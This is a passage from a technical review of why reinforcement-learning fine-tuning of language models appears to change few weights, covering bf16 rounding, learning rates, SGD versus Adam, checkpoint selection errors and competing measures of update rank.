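If rounding hides most of the changes, training and storing the weights in 32 bits should reveal them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO with SFT on a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and a robotics model to find out why RL damages existing abilities less. According to Zhu and colleagues, sparsity mostly vanished in that work under 32-bit storage, but task performance did not improve. Miahi and Belilovsky describe the result more strongly, saying that pure 32-bit training eliminates sparsity.

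The unchanged performance is more informative than the loss of sparsity. A 32-bit comparison detects practically any change to a weight, so sparsity was almost certain to disappear. But if the extra precision didn't improve performance, the small changes that bf16 would have hidden probably contributed little to the task.

Altaf found the same effect in training runs that did not involve RL. The first round of fine-tuning stored the weights in bf16, and 77–98% of them never changed. After Altaf switched to 32-bit weights, at most about 0.001% stayed unchanged in any run. The later runs used a learning rate of 0.00002 for SFT and 0.000005 for DPO. If the first round did too, the |w|/256 rule predicts that about 76% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights would stay fixed under SFT and 94% under DPO, close to what Altaf saw. An SFT run can therefore look as sparse as an RL run if rounding discards its small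 updates.

Rounding also matters for released models. OLMo 2 1B is an open model with a public checkpoint from each stage of training. Altaf found that its DPO and RL stages each changed the weights by less than half a percent of their overall size. Many changes this small would round away in bf16, and 39% of the entries in the DPO update and 52% in the RL update are exactly zero.

Zhu and colleagues kept the number format and raised the learning rate, so that weight changes too small to register in bf16 would become large enough. They report, without giving figures, that the sparsity "largely disappears", which confirms that the unchanged weights were receiving gradients. But a higher learning rate also takes the whole model further from its starting point, so the test doesn't isolate rounding the way measuring one update in several formats does.

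Developers can raise the learning rate only so far before training becomes unstable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, this happened above about 0.000005. So at the learning rates where RL works, most single-step updates are too small to change a weight's bf16 value.

### Is rounding the cause or an amplifier?

These results have narrowed the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues read the 2025 paper by Mukherjee and colleagues as attributing the sparsity to zero gradients, an explanation the later measurements rule out. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues themselves write that gradients would rarely be sparse with unlimited precision. They attribute the sparsity to many near-zero updates combined with rounding.

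Researchers still disagree about whether rounding and small steps are enough to explain the sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky argue that bf16 determines how large a weight change must be to take effect, and that RL's learning rates keep most changes below that size. Zhu and colleagues reply that rounding only amplifies an existing pattern. They argue that each RL step can shift the model's output probabilities only slightly, and that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the resulting update towards particular parts of each matrix. Changes elsewhere are small, in their account, and bf16 rounding hides them.

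They point out that their training software keeps the optimiser's quantities in 32 bits, so small changes can accumulate. They conclude that precision alone cannot explain the sparsity and that it "requires a consistent optimization bias". They are right about precision, since steady changes in one direction would alter almost every weight within a few hundred updates. But it does not follow that a consistent bias is required, because changes that cancel out would also leave a weight at its original value, wherever it is in the matrix.

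A better argument for a bias is that separate RL runs from the same starting model change more of the same weights than chance would predict. Uniformly random pushes would not produce this excess if all weights were the same size. But small weights are easier to change in bf16, so two runs that pushed every weight equally hard would still change many of the same ones. Zhu and colleagues find that RL changes the smallest weights more often than chance would predict, and they give the same reason. Rounding must therefore affect which weights change as well as how sparse the update looks.

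To test whether the pretrained structure causes the pattern, they rewrote the attention weights in two layers of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. In one layer they rotated the value and output matrices, and in the other they also reordered the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). The model still computed exactly the same function. After RL training, the overlap with a run on the original model fell to chance level in the two rewritten layers and stayed high in the others.

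This is good evidence that the pattern depends on how the weights are arranged, because the function and the training task stayed the same. But it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Rotating a matrix mixes its entries and so changes which are small, and reordering the heads moves the small entries to new positions. If small weights change most easily, the overlap should also collapse.

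The evidence for the rounding explanation is also incomplete. Measurements in several formats show that bf16 hides most weight changes, but the results would look much the same whether the hidden changes were evenly spread or concentrated. Raising the learning rate doesn't settle the question either, because both accounts predict that larger steps will reveal more changes. A decisive test would use the 32-bit changes before rounding to check whether weights of the same size change more in some parts of a matrix than in others.

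### Far fewer changes with plain SGD

Replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimiser, has an even larger effect on sparsity. SGD changes each weight by the learning rate times its gradient and keeps no running averages. If a weight's gradient is very small, its change is also very small, whereas Adam would scale the change up to around the learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues found that plain SGD works about as well in RL as AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, although researchers have long regarded SGD as a poor choice for training language models.

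They trained two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with GRPO, using both SGD and AdamW, and tested each on six benchmarks. With answers of up to about 3,000 tokens, the average scores were 55.8 for SGD and 55.6 for AdamW on Qwen3-8B, 48.6 and 46.0 on Qwen3-1.7B, and 29.4 and 29.2 on Llama. Scores were similarly close with longer answers, though AdamW was slightly ahead on Qwen3-1.7B. On code, SGD led by 8.7 points with answers of up to about 4,000 tokens. The main results tables omit the models' scores before training, so they don't show how much either optimiser improved the models.

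The difference in sparsity is much larger than the difference in scores. In the table, RLVE is a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks that become harder as the model improves.

| Model and training | Weights changed with AdamW | Weights changed with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, GRPO | 8.70% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics, GRPO | 8.91% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code, GRPO | 7.99% | 0.06% |
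| Qwen3-1.7B, RLVE, GRPO | 13.31% | 0.16% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, PPO | 12.1% | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics, PPO | 10.98% | 0.02% |

*Do We Need Adam?* (ICML 2026) reports in its abstract that SGD changes fewer than 0.02% of the weights, over 1,000 times fewer than AdamW. Only the first row of the table is clearly below 0.02%. The introduction gives a more cautious range of 0.02–0.46% and a factor of nearly 500 in some cases.

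Even these percentages depend on the test for a changed weight. Mukherjee and colleagues trained in bf16 with 32-bit master weights and again used the absolute tolerance of 0.00001, which can miss changes in small weights. This matters most for SGD, because its very small updates can change the bf16 values of only very small weights, for which the test is unreliable. A bitwise count for SGD could therefore be many times higher than the reported 0.02%. It would probably raise the AdamW figures too, so the ratio between the optimisers is uncertain.

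Adding momentum to SGD, so that it follows a running average of past gradients, left the sparsity at 99.94–99.99%. RMSProp, which lacks momentum but scales each weight's step as Adam does, changed about 13.5% of the weights, more than AdamW did. The scaling therefore makes updates denser, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that it does so by enlarging small changes that would otherwise be lost to rounding. SGD also needed a much higher learning rate than AdamW, so its sparsity does not come from reusing AdamW's learning rate, which would have been too low for it.

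The level of sparsity in RL therefore depends on the optimiser. Models with similar scores can differ by a factor of about a hundred in how many weights appear to have changed. The SGD result also gives some support to Zhu and colleagues' view that RL pushes some weights much harder than others. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so if only a few weights move far enough to register, their gradients must have been larger or more consistent than those of the other weights. Adam's scaling evens out much of that difference.

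## How sparse are updates from reinforcement learning and from supervised training?

Most comparisons of RL with SFT rely on released checkpoints, because repeating the training of large models is expensive. Four surveys of such checkpoints give very different figures.

| Survey | Test for an unchanged weight | Number format | Unchanged after RL or preference training | Unchanged after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
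| Mukherjee and colleagues | Absolute, 0.00001 | bf16 | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Relative, 0.1% (same as exact equality) | bf16 | 36.3–91.7% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Altaf, OLMo 2 1B | Exact equality | bf16 | 38.8% (DPO), 51.6% (RL) | No comparable figure |
| Bai and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Not stated | Not stated | 2.2% | 2.2% |

In the first two surveys, supervised training changed far more of the weights than RL or DPO did. Supervised training of Tulu 3 8B left 6.8% of the weights unchanged, and the DPO stage that followed left 81.4% unchanged (76.0% at the strictest tolerance). In Klear-Reasoner-8B, a mathematics and coding model, 0.6% of the weights were unchanged after SFT and 69.5% after RL. The choice of tolerance cannot explain gaps this large.

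The share of weights that RL leaves unchanged varies a lot. In the survey by Zhu and colleagues, the five lowest figures, from 36% to 54%, all come from models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight starting point, and the highest comes from a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. But size does not explain all of the variation, because a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model had 68.3% of its weights unchanged, compared with about 80% for models with four and eight billion weights. *Sparsity Curse* measured additional open RL models with the absolute test and also found sparse updates.

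*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) also reports that 5–30% of weights changed, but this should not count as a replication. Many of its figures match those of Mukherjee and colleagues to the decimal, including the overlaps between runs and the benchmark scores. Some are listed for the wrong model. The 68.5% and 95.2% given for Eurus-2-7B are the earlier paper's results for DeepSeekMath and the 70-billion-weight Tulu model. Balashov also wrongly expands GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) as "Gated PPO". A few numbers are new, but the paper gives too little detail to show that they come from separate measurements.

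### Larger updates leave fewer weights unchanged

Altaf measured the size of each update and the share of its entries that are exactly zero. Size is the square root of the ratio of the update's energy to the original weights' energy, so a 10% update changes a typical weight by roughly a tenth of its magnitude.

These two measurements are closely related, and a short calculation shows why. A bf16 weight w keeps its value if its change is smaller than half a rounding step, which averages about 0.28% of the weight. Suppose that the weights and their changes both follow bell curves, that the two are independent, and that the update has relative size r. The ratio of change to weight then follows a known distribution (the Cauchy distribution), and the share of unchanged weights is

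(2/π) · arctan(0.0028 / r).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the sizes that Altaf measured.

| Update | Relative size | Entries exactly zero | Estimate from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, from its base | 89% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base to instruct | 12.7% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, base to instruct | 6.2% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
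| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% | 15% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.4% | 38.8% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL stage | 0.3% | 51.6% | 48% |

The estimate is rough for the two smallest updates, because rounding contributes to their measured size and the published sizes have only one digit. It still comes within four points of every measurement without using any information about how the model was trained. For these models, at least, the number of unchanged bf16 weights is mostly an indirect measure of the update's size.

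The fit is also weak evidence against the idea that RL trains a small subnetwork. If the OLMo RL stage had changed only a few weights, more entries should be zero than the size of the update implies. The excess is under four percentage points, which is within the error from rounding the update's size to 0.3%. This result comes from one small model, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for a larger RL run.

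SFT changed the OLMo weights by 9.8% of their size, far more than either later stage. The total update from the base model to the final instruct model has almost exactly the same size and shape as the SFT update alone. Comparing the final RL model with the base model would therefore measure the SFT update and lead to the wrong conclusion that RL produces dense updates.

### Choosing and checking the starting checkpoint

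Even with the right stage in mind, it is easy to pick the wrong file. Altaf checks each pair by computing the cosine between the two sets of weights,

cos(θ⁰, θ¹) = θ⁰ · θ¹ / (‖θ⁰‖ ‖θ¹‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was at least 0.99 for seven pairs of base and instruct models. For three models that had gone through much longer training on code or mathematics, it was between 0.20 and 0.60.

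For OLMo 2 1B, the cosine between the SFT model and the main release of the base model was 0.00 over all 112 matrices. The two checkpoints do not share a random initialisation. The developers also published the base model's intermediate checkpoints as separate branches, and the last checkpoint of the third "mid-training" run had a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model. Altaf treats this checkpoint as the parent because the 1B model used only that run, but has not confirmed with the maintainers why the main release does not match.

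A sparsity measurement would not reveal such a mistake. Two unrelated bf16 models of similar scale agree on about 0.1% of their weights by chance, so the comparison would look like a very dense update. Real training can leave almost as few weights unchanged, such as the 0.6% in Klear-Reasoner's SFT stage.

Comparing against the correct parent is also complicated, because its developers stored it in 32 bits. Altaf finds that 0.0% of the entries in the SFT update are exactly zero. A 32-bit number almost never equals a bf16 number, so this would be true even if training had barely moved the weights. A meaningful count would require first rounding the parent to bf16.

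The cosine check detects mix-ups between unrelated models but not between closely related ones. A base model and its instruct version have a cosine of 0.99 or more, so the check would miss a mix-up between them. Such a mix-up may explain the strangest result in the surveys.

### Why 98% of the weights in Qwen3-14B seem to have changed

Bai and colleagues compared three fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B with what their table calls the "Qwen3-14B base". Two were trained with SFT on worked solutions, one on solutions with long written reasoning ("think") and the other on solutions without it ("no-think"). The third was trained with RL.

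| | SFT, no-think | SFT, think | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights changed | 97.83% | 97.80% | 97.81% |
| Embeddings changed | 97.04% | 97.04% | 97.03% |
| Layers changed | 97.87% | 97.84% | 97.94% |
| Normalisation weights changed | 55.23% | 55.23% | 55.23% |
| Output head changed | 97.89% | 97.88% | 97.94% |
| Total change magnitude | 29,462 | 29,034 | 29,134 |

Normalisation weights, which rescale the vectors between the steps of a layer, make up a tiny part of the model. Bai and colleagues conclude that updates are widespread under both methods, and that RL models generalise better because of their training objective, not because they change fewer weights. They also take a difference in the output head as a sign that RL mainly reshapes the final predictions, but that difference is at most 0.06 percentage points.

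Zhu and colleagues found 68.3% of the weights unchanged in a Qwen3-14B RL model and 18.8% in its SFT counterpart. They seem to have used the same files as Bai and colleagues, who say their 14-billion-weight models are the released checkpoints from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). That paper introduced the UniReason-Qwen3-14B models, and Zhu and colleagues cite it and list the UniReason models by name.

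The test used to decide whether a weight has changed might explain part of the disagreement. Bai and colleagues report neither a threshold nor a number format. If they compared 32-bit files for exact equality, almost every weight would count as changed after any kind of training. That would explain the 98% figure, but not why the three columns are so similar.

The total weight change differs by less than 2% between RL and SFT, even though the two methods should have moved the weights by very different amounts. Exactly the same share of normalisation weights also changed in all three models. In the recipe that Bai and colleagues describe, RL made 140 steps with four updates each at a learning rate of 0.000001, and SFT made about 138 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005. If every update moved a weight in the same direction, the weight would change by at most about 0.0006 in RL and 0.007 in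 SFT.

A wrong reference model would explain these coincidences. Qwen publishes the model before post-training as Qwen3-14B-Base and the finished assistant as Qwen3-14B, and the paper evaluates both. If the comparison used the finished assistant as the reference, most of the measured difference would come from Qwen's post-training. That part would be the same in every column, and the new SFT or RL run would contribute little by comparison.

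Other numbers support this explanation. Altaf found 2.1% of weights unchanged between the base and finished versions of Qwen3-8B, almost the same as the 2.2% here. By the size formula, if 2.2% of weights are unchanged in bf16, the update was about 8% of the weights' size. The RL run could hardly have produced an update that large, because even if every step had moved the weights in the same direction, the total would be roughly 2–4% of the size of typical Qwen weights. A normalisation weight near 1 would also have to move by at least 0.002 to change in bf16, more than three times as far as steady RL updates would take it.

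This is still an inference. The table's label contradicts it, and no published work has confirmed or corrected the result. The paper gives the number of changed weights as 1.44 billion, but 98% of this model's weights would be about 14 billion, so the table contains at least one error. Comparing the same files with Qwen3-14B-Base would settle the question in an afternoon. Until then, the 98% figure is weak evidence that RL updates are dense.

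### Tests of what makes updates sparse

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the cause of the sparsity by varying one part of the training at a time. They began with the KL penalty, which many RL methods use to keep a model's output probabilities close to those of a reference model. The penalty discourages large changes, but removing it had little effect on sparsity. GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO's updates are also sparse, and it has no KL penalty.

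The test removes only the explicit penalty. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL stays close to the current model even without it, because methods such as GRPO limit how much an update can gain by making an answer more or less likely. They found that divergence from the starting model remained bounded in a run without the penalty. So the explicit penalty is probably not the cause, but a more general tendency of RL to make small changes could be.

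Mukherjee and colleagues also found that gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large gradients, had little effect. This is less surprising under Adam, whose steps barely depend on the overall size of the gradients.

Their preferred explanation is that sparsity comes from training on in-distribution data, meaning text that the model was already likely to write. To test this, they used rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to each problem and is then trained with SFT on its own correct answers. They also looked at DPO on unfamiliar answers.

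| Model | Training | Close to the model's own output? | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same, repeated with new answers (RAFT++) | Yes | 69.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | SFT on other answers | No | 6.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO after SFT | Yes | 81.4% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO | No | 7.7% |

Update sparsity clearly varies with the training data rather than the training method, as SFT updates can be very sparse and DPO updates can be dense. This is good evidence against RL objectives having a special tendency to produce sparse updates.

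There is also a mathematical reason why a model's own answers might lead to smaller updates. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y. If it trains on its own answers without any selection, the average push on the weights is

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Individual answers still push the weights around, but these pushes cancel on average. Selecting the correct answers leaves only the part that separates them from the incorrect ones. Answers from another source push steadily towards that source's style and content. This fits the finding in *Do We Need Adam?* that successive gradients point in nearly the same direction in SFT and in unrelated directions in RL.

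The individual tests have problems, though. The Zephyr result is the main evidence on DPO, and Mukherjee and colleagues do not say which checkpoint they compared Zephyr with. Zephyr's developers ran an SFT stage before DPO, so a comparison with the original Mistral model would include the SFT changes, which alone would make the update look dense. The paper's table also lists a dense DPO result for a Llama model, but its figure of 6.8% is identical to the SFT figure in the row above. The text gives the same 6.8% for Zephyr, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

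Their survey also includes a counterexample. Mistral ORPO beta was trained on a fixed set of preference data, starting from a base model with no earlier SFT stage to make it more likely to produce similar responses. By their account its update should be dense, but 76.9% of the weights did not change. The two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B both used the model's own answers, yet the sparsity of their updates differs by more than 20 percentage points. Something besides the source of the data must have a large effect, perhaps just the amount of training.

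### Could the learning rate explain the difference?

The RL checkpoints, which had sparser updates than the SFT checkpoints, were also trained at lower learning rates. Piskorz and colleagues found in the original papers that the Tulu 3 8B SFT stage used 0.000005, Math-Shepherd's PPO and DeepSeekMath's GRPO used 0.000001, and PRIME used 0.0000005. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* gives a higher rate, 0.000003, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the largest model in the survey. That is not far below the Tulu SFT rate, so the learning rate alone does not explain why 86.0% of R1-Zero's weights stayed unchanged. The sparsity paper reports a peak rate of 0.0000005 for its DPO experiments with the Tulu model, a tenth of the SFT rate. At that rate, a weight of 0.01 needs 62 steps in one direction before its bf16 value changes, compared with seven at the SFT rate.

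The size formula gives a rough estimate of how much the learning rate could matter. The Tulu SFT update left 6.8% of the weights unchanged, so it should be about 2.6% of the weights' size. If the learning rate had been ten times lower, with the same number of updates, the total movement would have been about ten times smaller, whether the steps add up or partly cancel. Around half of the weights would then have stayed unchanged. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the absolute test makes the 6.8% too high. So the learning rate could plausibly explain half or more of the gap between SFT and DPO in this model, but probably not all of it.

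The UniReason models come closer to a fair comparison. They share a base model and a set of 47,000 mathematics problems, and Zhu and colleagues describe them as matched on mathematics performance. But the SFT learning rate in the recipe is fifty times the RL rate, which is more than enough to account for the difference in sparsity between these two models. Lowering the SFT rate to the RL rate would raise the estimated share of unchanged weights from 18.8% to about 96%. RL also made four times as many updates, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to 83–92%, still above the 68.3% measured for RL.

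Such estimates make the doubtful assumption that training would otherwise proceed in the same way. An SFT run at a fiftieth of the learning rate might hardly learn the new answers. If it needed many more updates to reach the same performance, its final update could still be dense. The available comparisons do not test whether SFT updates are denser than RL updates at the same settings, which is a separate question from whether they are denser for the same result.

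*Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* offers some evidence from robotics that limiting the updates in SFT can make them sparse, even when a model does not learn from its own output. Ordinary SFT densely overwrote the robot-control models, while SFT with a weighting that limits its updates changed only a small part of the weights.

None of these comparisons changes only the source of the answers while keeping the learning rate, the number of updates and the number format the same. A direct test would run SFT on a model's own answers and on another model's answers, each at a typical SFT learning rate and a typical RL learning rate. At each rate, the two datasets should give very different sparsity if the data source is the main cause, and similar sparsity if the learning rate is. The evidence doesn't yet show that training on familiar data is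 the main cause. It is a plausible contributing cause, with a good theoretical reason behind it, but the learning rate is at least as well supported.

### Sparsity depends on how long the model trained

The number of updates also matters, and the evidence for this is better because researchers can follow a single run. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 intermediate checkpoints of PRIME. On average, about 7% of the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints. The share of weights unchanged from the starting model fell quickly at first and then more slowly, towards about 80%. Of the 28% of weights that differed from their starting values at some checkpoint, more than a quarter later returned to those values.

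The other 72% of the weights showed no change in any interval. If each interval had changed a random 7% of the weights, only about 23% (0.93²⁰) would have been left untouched after 20 intervals, so the same weights must have changed repeatedly. This could happen because small weights change most easily in bf16, or because training does concentrate its updates in certain parts of the model. Some of the weights counted as unchanged may have changed and returned between two saves or moved by less than the tolerance, and the 32-bit master weights probably moved in nearly every case.

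Sparsity can keep falling even as its curve flattens, so the flattening does not establish Mukherjee and colleagues' inference that sparsity converges and that most weights would stay fixed even in much longer training. Purely random updates, for example, would make sparsity fall more and more slowly without ever settling. At a learning rate of 0.000001, they would leave 79% of weights near 0.01 unchanged after 600 updates, 47% after 2,400 and 24% after 9,600.

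In other long runs, sparsity seems to keep falling. Zhu and colleagues measured five RL models that all started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model. In the two from ProRL, which trained for more than 3,000 steps, 38.4% and 36.3% of weights were unchanged, compared with 45.5–53.8% in the other three. The runs also used different data and methods, so length may not be the only reason. In a separate run that Zhu and colleagues trained themselves, the share of changed weights was larger at 720 updates than at 240, and larger again at 1,200. *Sparsity Curse* also reports a gradual fall in sparsity during PPO training of models with one and four billion weights.

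The best evidence for a floor is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had 86.0% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps, more than 20 times as many steps as PRIME took. If that figure is right, random movement alone cannot explain the sparsity, especially at R1-Zero's higher learning rate. But R1-Zero is far larger than the other models. DeepSeek also released both R1-Zero and its base model in an 8-bit format, although Mukherjee and colleagues describe all their checkpoints as bf16. Converting the files to bf16 would not restore the lost precision. Because an 8-bit format has larger rounding steps than bf16, it can hide more changes, so the 86% may partly reflect the format.

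## How is the rank of an update measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Almost every fine-tuning update strictly has full rank, because small errors across the matrix, such as those from bf16 rounding, push every singular value above zero. Researchers therefore use softer measures of rank, which differ in how much they count directions with small singular values. Five are in common use, and their values for the same matrix can range from 11 to 1,000.

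### Five formulas

All five start from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ of ΔW, where r is the smaller side of the matrix. Most of them use the energy shares

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²),

the fraction of the update's energy in each direction.

The threshold count, or numerical rank, is the number of singular values above a cutoff. Software often derives the cutoff from the precision of the numbers. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives the default in the mathematics program Matlab as the longer side of the matrix times the gap between σ₁ and the next number the format can hold. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of 32-bit numbers with σ₁ = 10, this cutoff is about 0.001. Altaf uses a much higher cutoff, 1% of σ₁, and notes that Mukherjee and colleagues do not state the cutoff behind their "nearly full-rank" result.

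The energy rank is the smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ reaches a chosen share, usually 0.9. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) applies this measure to simulated networks and describes any choice of share as arbitrary.

The effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it in 2007 because standard optimisation methods cannot minimise a whole number such as the rank, and they wanted a version that varies smoothly. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, qᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ), and define

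effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ).

The exponent is the entropy of the shares, which is larger when the shares are more even. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is ln k, so its exponential is k.

The participation ratio is 1 / Σ pᵢ². The stable rank divides the energy by the square of the largest singular value:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖₂² = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁² = 1 / p₁.

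Here ‖ΔW‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the energy, and ‖ΔW‖₂, the spectral norm, is σ₁.

Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Rudelson and Vershynin (2008) call the stable rank the "numerical rank" in *Sampling from large matrices*, and Ipsen and Saibaba note that it is also called the "effective rank". Two papers that report a numerical rank may mean quantities that differ a hundredfold, so a reader needs the formula to know which one each paper used.

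### One spectrum, five answers

Suppose an update to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has one direction of strength 10 and 999 directions of strength 1. Its energy, the sum of the squared strengths, is 100 + 999 = 1,099.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values of at least 0.1 (1% of 10) | 1,000 |
| Effective rank | 1,009 × exp(−(10/1,009) × ln 10) | 986 |
| Energy rank | 1 strong direction + 890 weak ones | 891 |
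| Participation ratio | 1,099² / (100² + 999) | 110 |
| Stable rank | 1,099 / 100 | 11 |

The threshold count is 1,000 because each weak direction has 10% of the top strength, which is above the 1% cutoff, and every direction above the cutoff counts in full. With a cutoff of 11%, the count would be 1. Real spectra fall off more gradually, but the cutoff still affects the count. When Altaf raised the cutoff from 1% to 10%, the count for one SFT update fell from 97% to 79% of full rank.

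The effective rank is only 14 lower than the threshold count because the directions' shares of the summed singular values are close to even. The strong direction is ten times as strong as any other, but there are 999 others, so its share is about 1%.

The energy rank is the number of directions needed to reach 90% of the total energy of 1,099, which is 989.1. The strong direction supplies 100 and each weak one supplies 1, so reaching that threshold takes the strong direction and 890 weak ones, for an energy rank of 891. Most of the shortfall from 1,000 comes from leaving out the last tenth of the energy, since the energy rank would be 900 even if all 1,000 singular values were equal. For this spectrum, a 50% threshold would give an energy rank of 451, and a 99% threshold would give 990.

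The energy rank can also drop steeply. If the strong direction had strength 95, it would hold just over 90% of the energy by itself, so the energy rank would be 1. The effective rank would still be about 737.

The participation ratio squares the energy shares, which gives more weight to the strong direction. That direction has 100 times the energy of a weak one, so its squared share is 10,000 times as large and makes up about 91% of the sum of squared shares. The stable rank depends only on the strong direction's share, which is 100/1,099, or about one eleventh. The whole update therefore has about as much energy as 11 directions of that strength.

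All five answers are correct. The update uses all 1,000 directions, but one of them holds 9% of the energy, a hundred times as much as any other.

### Why three of the measures belong to one family

The threshold count, the participation ratio and the stable rank are versions of one formula, which Altaf uses to explain the disagreement. For an order α, which can be any non-negative number except 1, the formula is

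R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

The measure R_α = (Σᵢ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)), where pᵢ is the share of the update's energy in direction i, is the exponential of the Rényi entropy of order α. At order 0, every direction with some energy adds 1 to the sum, so R₀ is the ordinary rank. Counting only the directions above a cutoff gives the threshold count. At order 2, the measure is 1/Σᵢ pᵢ², the participation ratio. As α grows towards infinity, the largest share, p₁, dominates the sum, so R_α is approximately p₁^(α/(1−α)), which tends to 1/p₁, the stable rank.

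The higher the order, the more the strongest directions determine the result. For the spectrum above, the formula gives 1,000 at order 0, 110 at order 2, 24 at order 4 and 11 as the order approaches infinity. According to *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), ecologists have long used the same family of measures to count the "effective number of species" in a community. A forest with one dominant tree species and hundreds of rare ones poses the same counting problem as an update with one strong direction and many weak ones.

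The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the energy shares pᵢ. Roy and Vetterli's effective rank is similar but uses the entropy of qᵢ, which is computed from the singular values without squaring them. On this spectrum, the result is 723 with squaring and 986 without. Both versions are in use, and *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes a family of effective ranks for each.

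The energy rank is not a member either, because it adds up shares until they reach a target instead of averaging over them. Its place among the five measures therefore varies. It is the lowest when all singular values are equal, but it came third for the spectrum above. The threshold count's place also varies, because it depends on the cutoff. The other three always come in the same order, with the stable rank lowest, the participation ratio next and the effective rank highest. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the order-1 value. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, prove that the stable rank never exceeds the effective rank, which never exceeds the true rank. Because this order holds for every matrix, a stable rank below the effective rank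 is not a finding about fine-tuning.

### What a high order loses

The stable rank depends only on the top direction's share of the energy, so it is the same for spectra that differ only further down. If two directions each hold half of the energy, the stable rank is 2. If one direction holds half and two others hold a quarter each, it is still 2, but the participation ratio rises from 2 to 2.67. For this reason Del Giudice, who writes about data from psychology, considers the infinite order too insensitive for most purposes and recommends order 1.

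The stable rank also breaks some rules that hold for ordinary rank. Deleting a column never raises a matrix's ordinary rank, but it can raise the stable rank. Ipsen and Saibaba use a diagonal matrix with a spectrum like the one above, a single large entry among ones, and deleting the column with the large entry raises its stable rank from 11 to 999. The stable rank of a combined update can also exceed the sum of the stable ranks from each training stage. If a later stage reduced the strong direction from 10 to 1 and changed nothing else, the two stages' updates would have stable ranks of 11 and 1, but the combined update would have a stable rank of 1,000.

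Altaf also computes the stable rank without the top direction to guard against a single outlier. The low-order measures still have the opposite weakness, because they give weight to hundreds of faint directions that may be only noise.

### The noise baseline

Even though a random matrix has no structure, its singular values are far from equal. In a large square random matrix, they range from nearly zero to a fairly sharp maximum, so every measure except the plain rank gives it less than full rank. A value for ΔW therefore means little without the noise baseline, which is the value for a random matrix of the same shape.

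For the stable rank, the baseline follows in two steps. Fill an m × n matrix with independent random numbers that have a mean of zero and a mean square of 1. It has mn entries, so its energy is about mn. Its largest singular value is close to √m + √n, by the Bai–Yin law, which *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) sets out. Dividing the energy by the square of this value gives

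stable rank of noise ≈ mn / (√m + √n)².

For a square matrix this is n²/(4n) = n/4, a quarter of full rank. The scale of the random numbers doesn't matter, because multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change any of the five measures, as long as the cutoff is a percentage of σ₁.

The noise baseline depends on the matrix's shape. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the query and output matrices are square, with 896 rows and columns, and the formula gives 0.25 of full rank. It gives 0.53 for the key and value matrices, which are 128 × 896, and 0.49 for the feed-forward matrices. A stable rank of 0.25 of full rank would therefore match pure noise in a query matrix but be about half the noise value in a key matrix. Altaf checked the formula by subtracting one random initialisation of the model from another, and the result agreed to within 0.01 for every shape.

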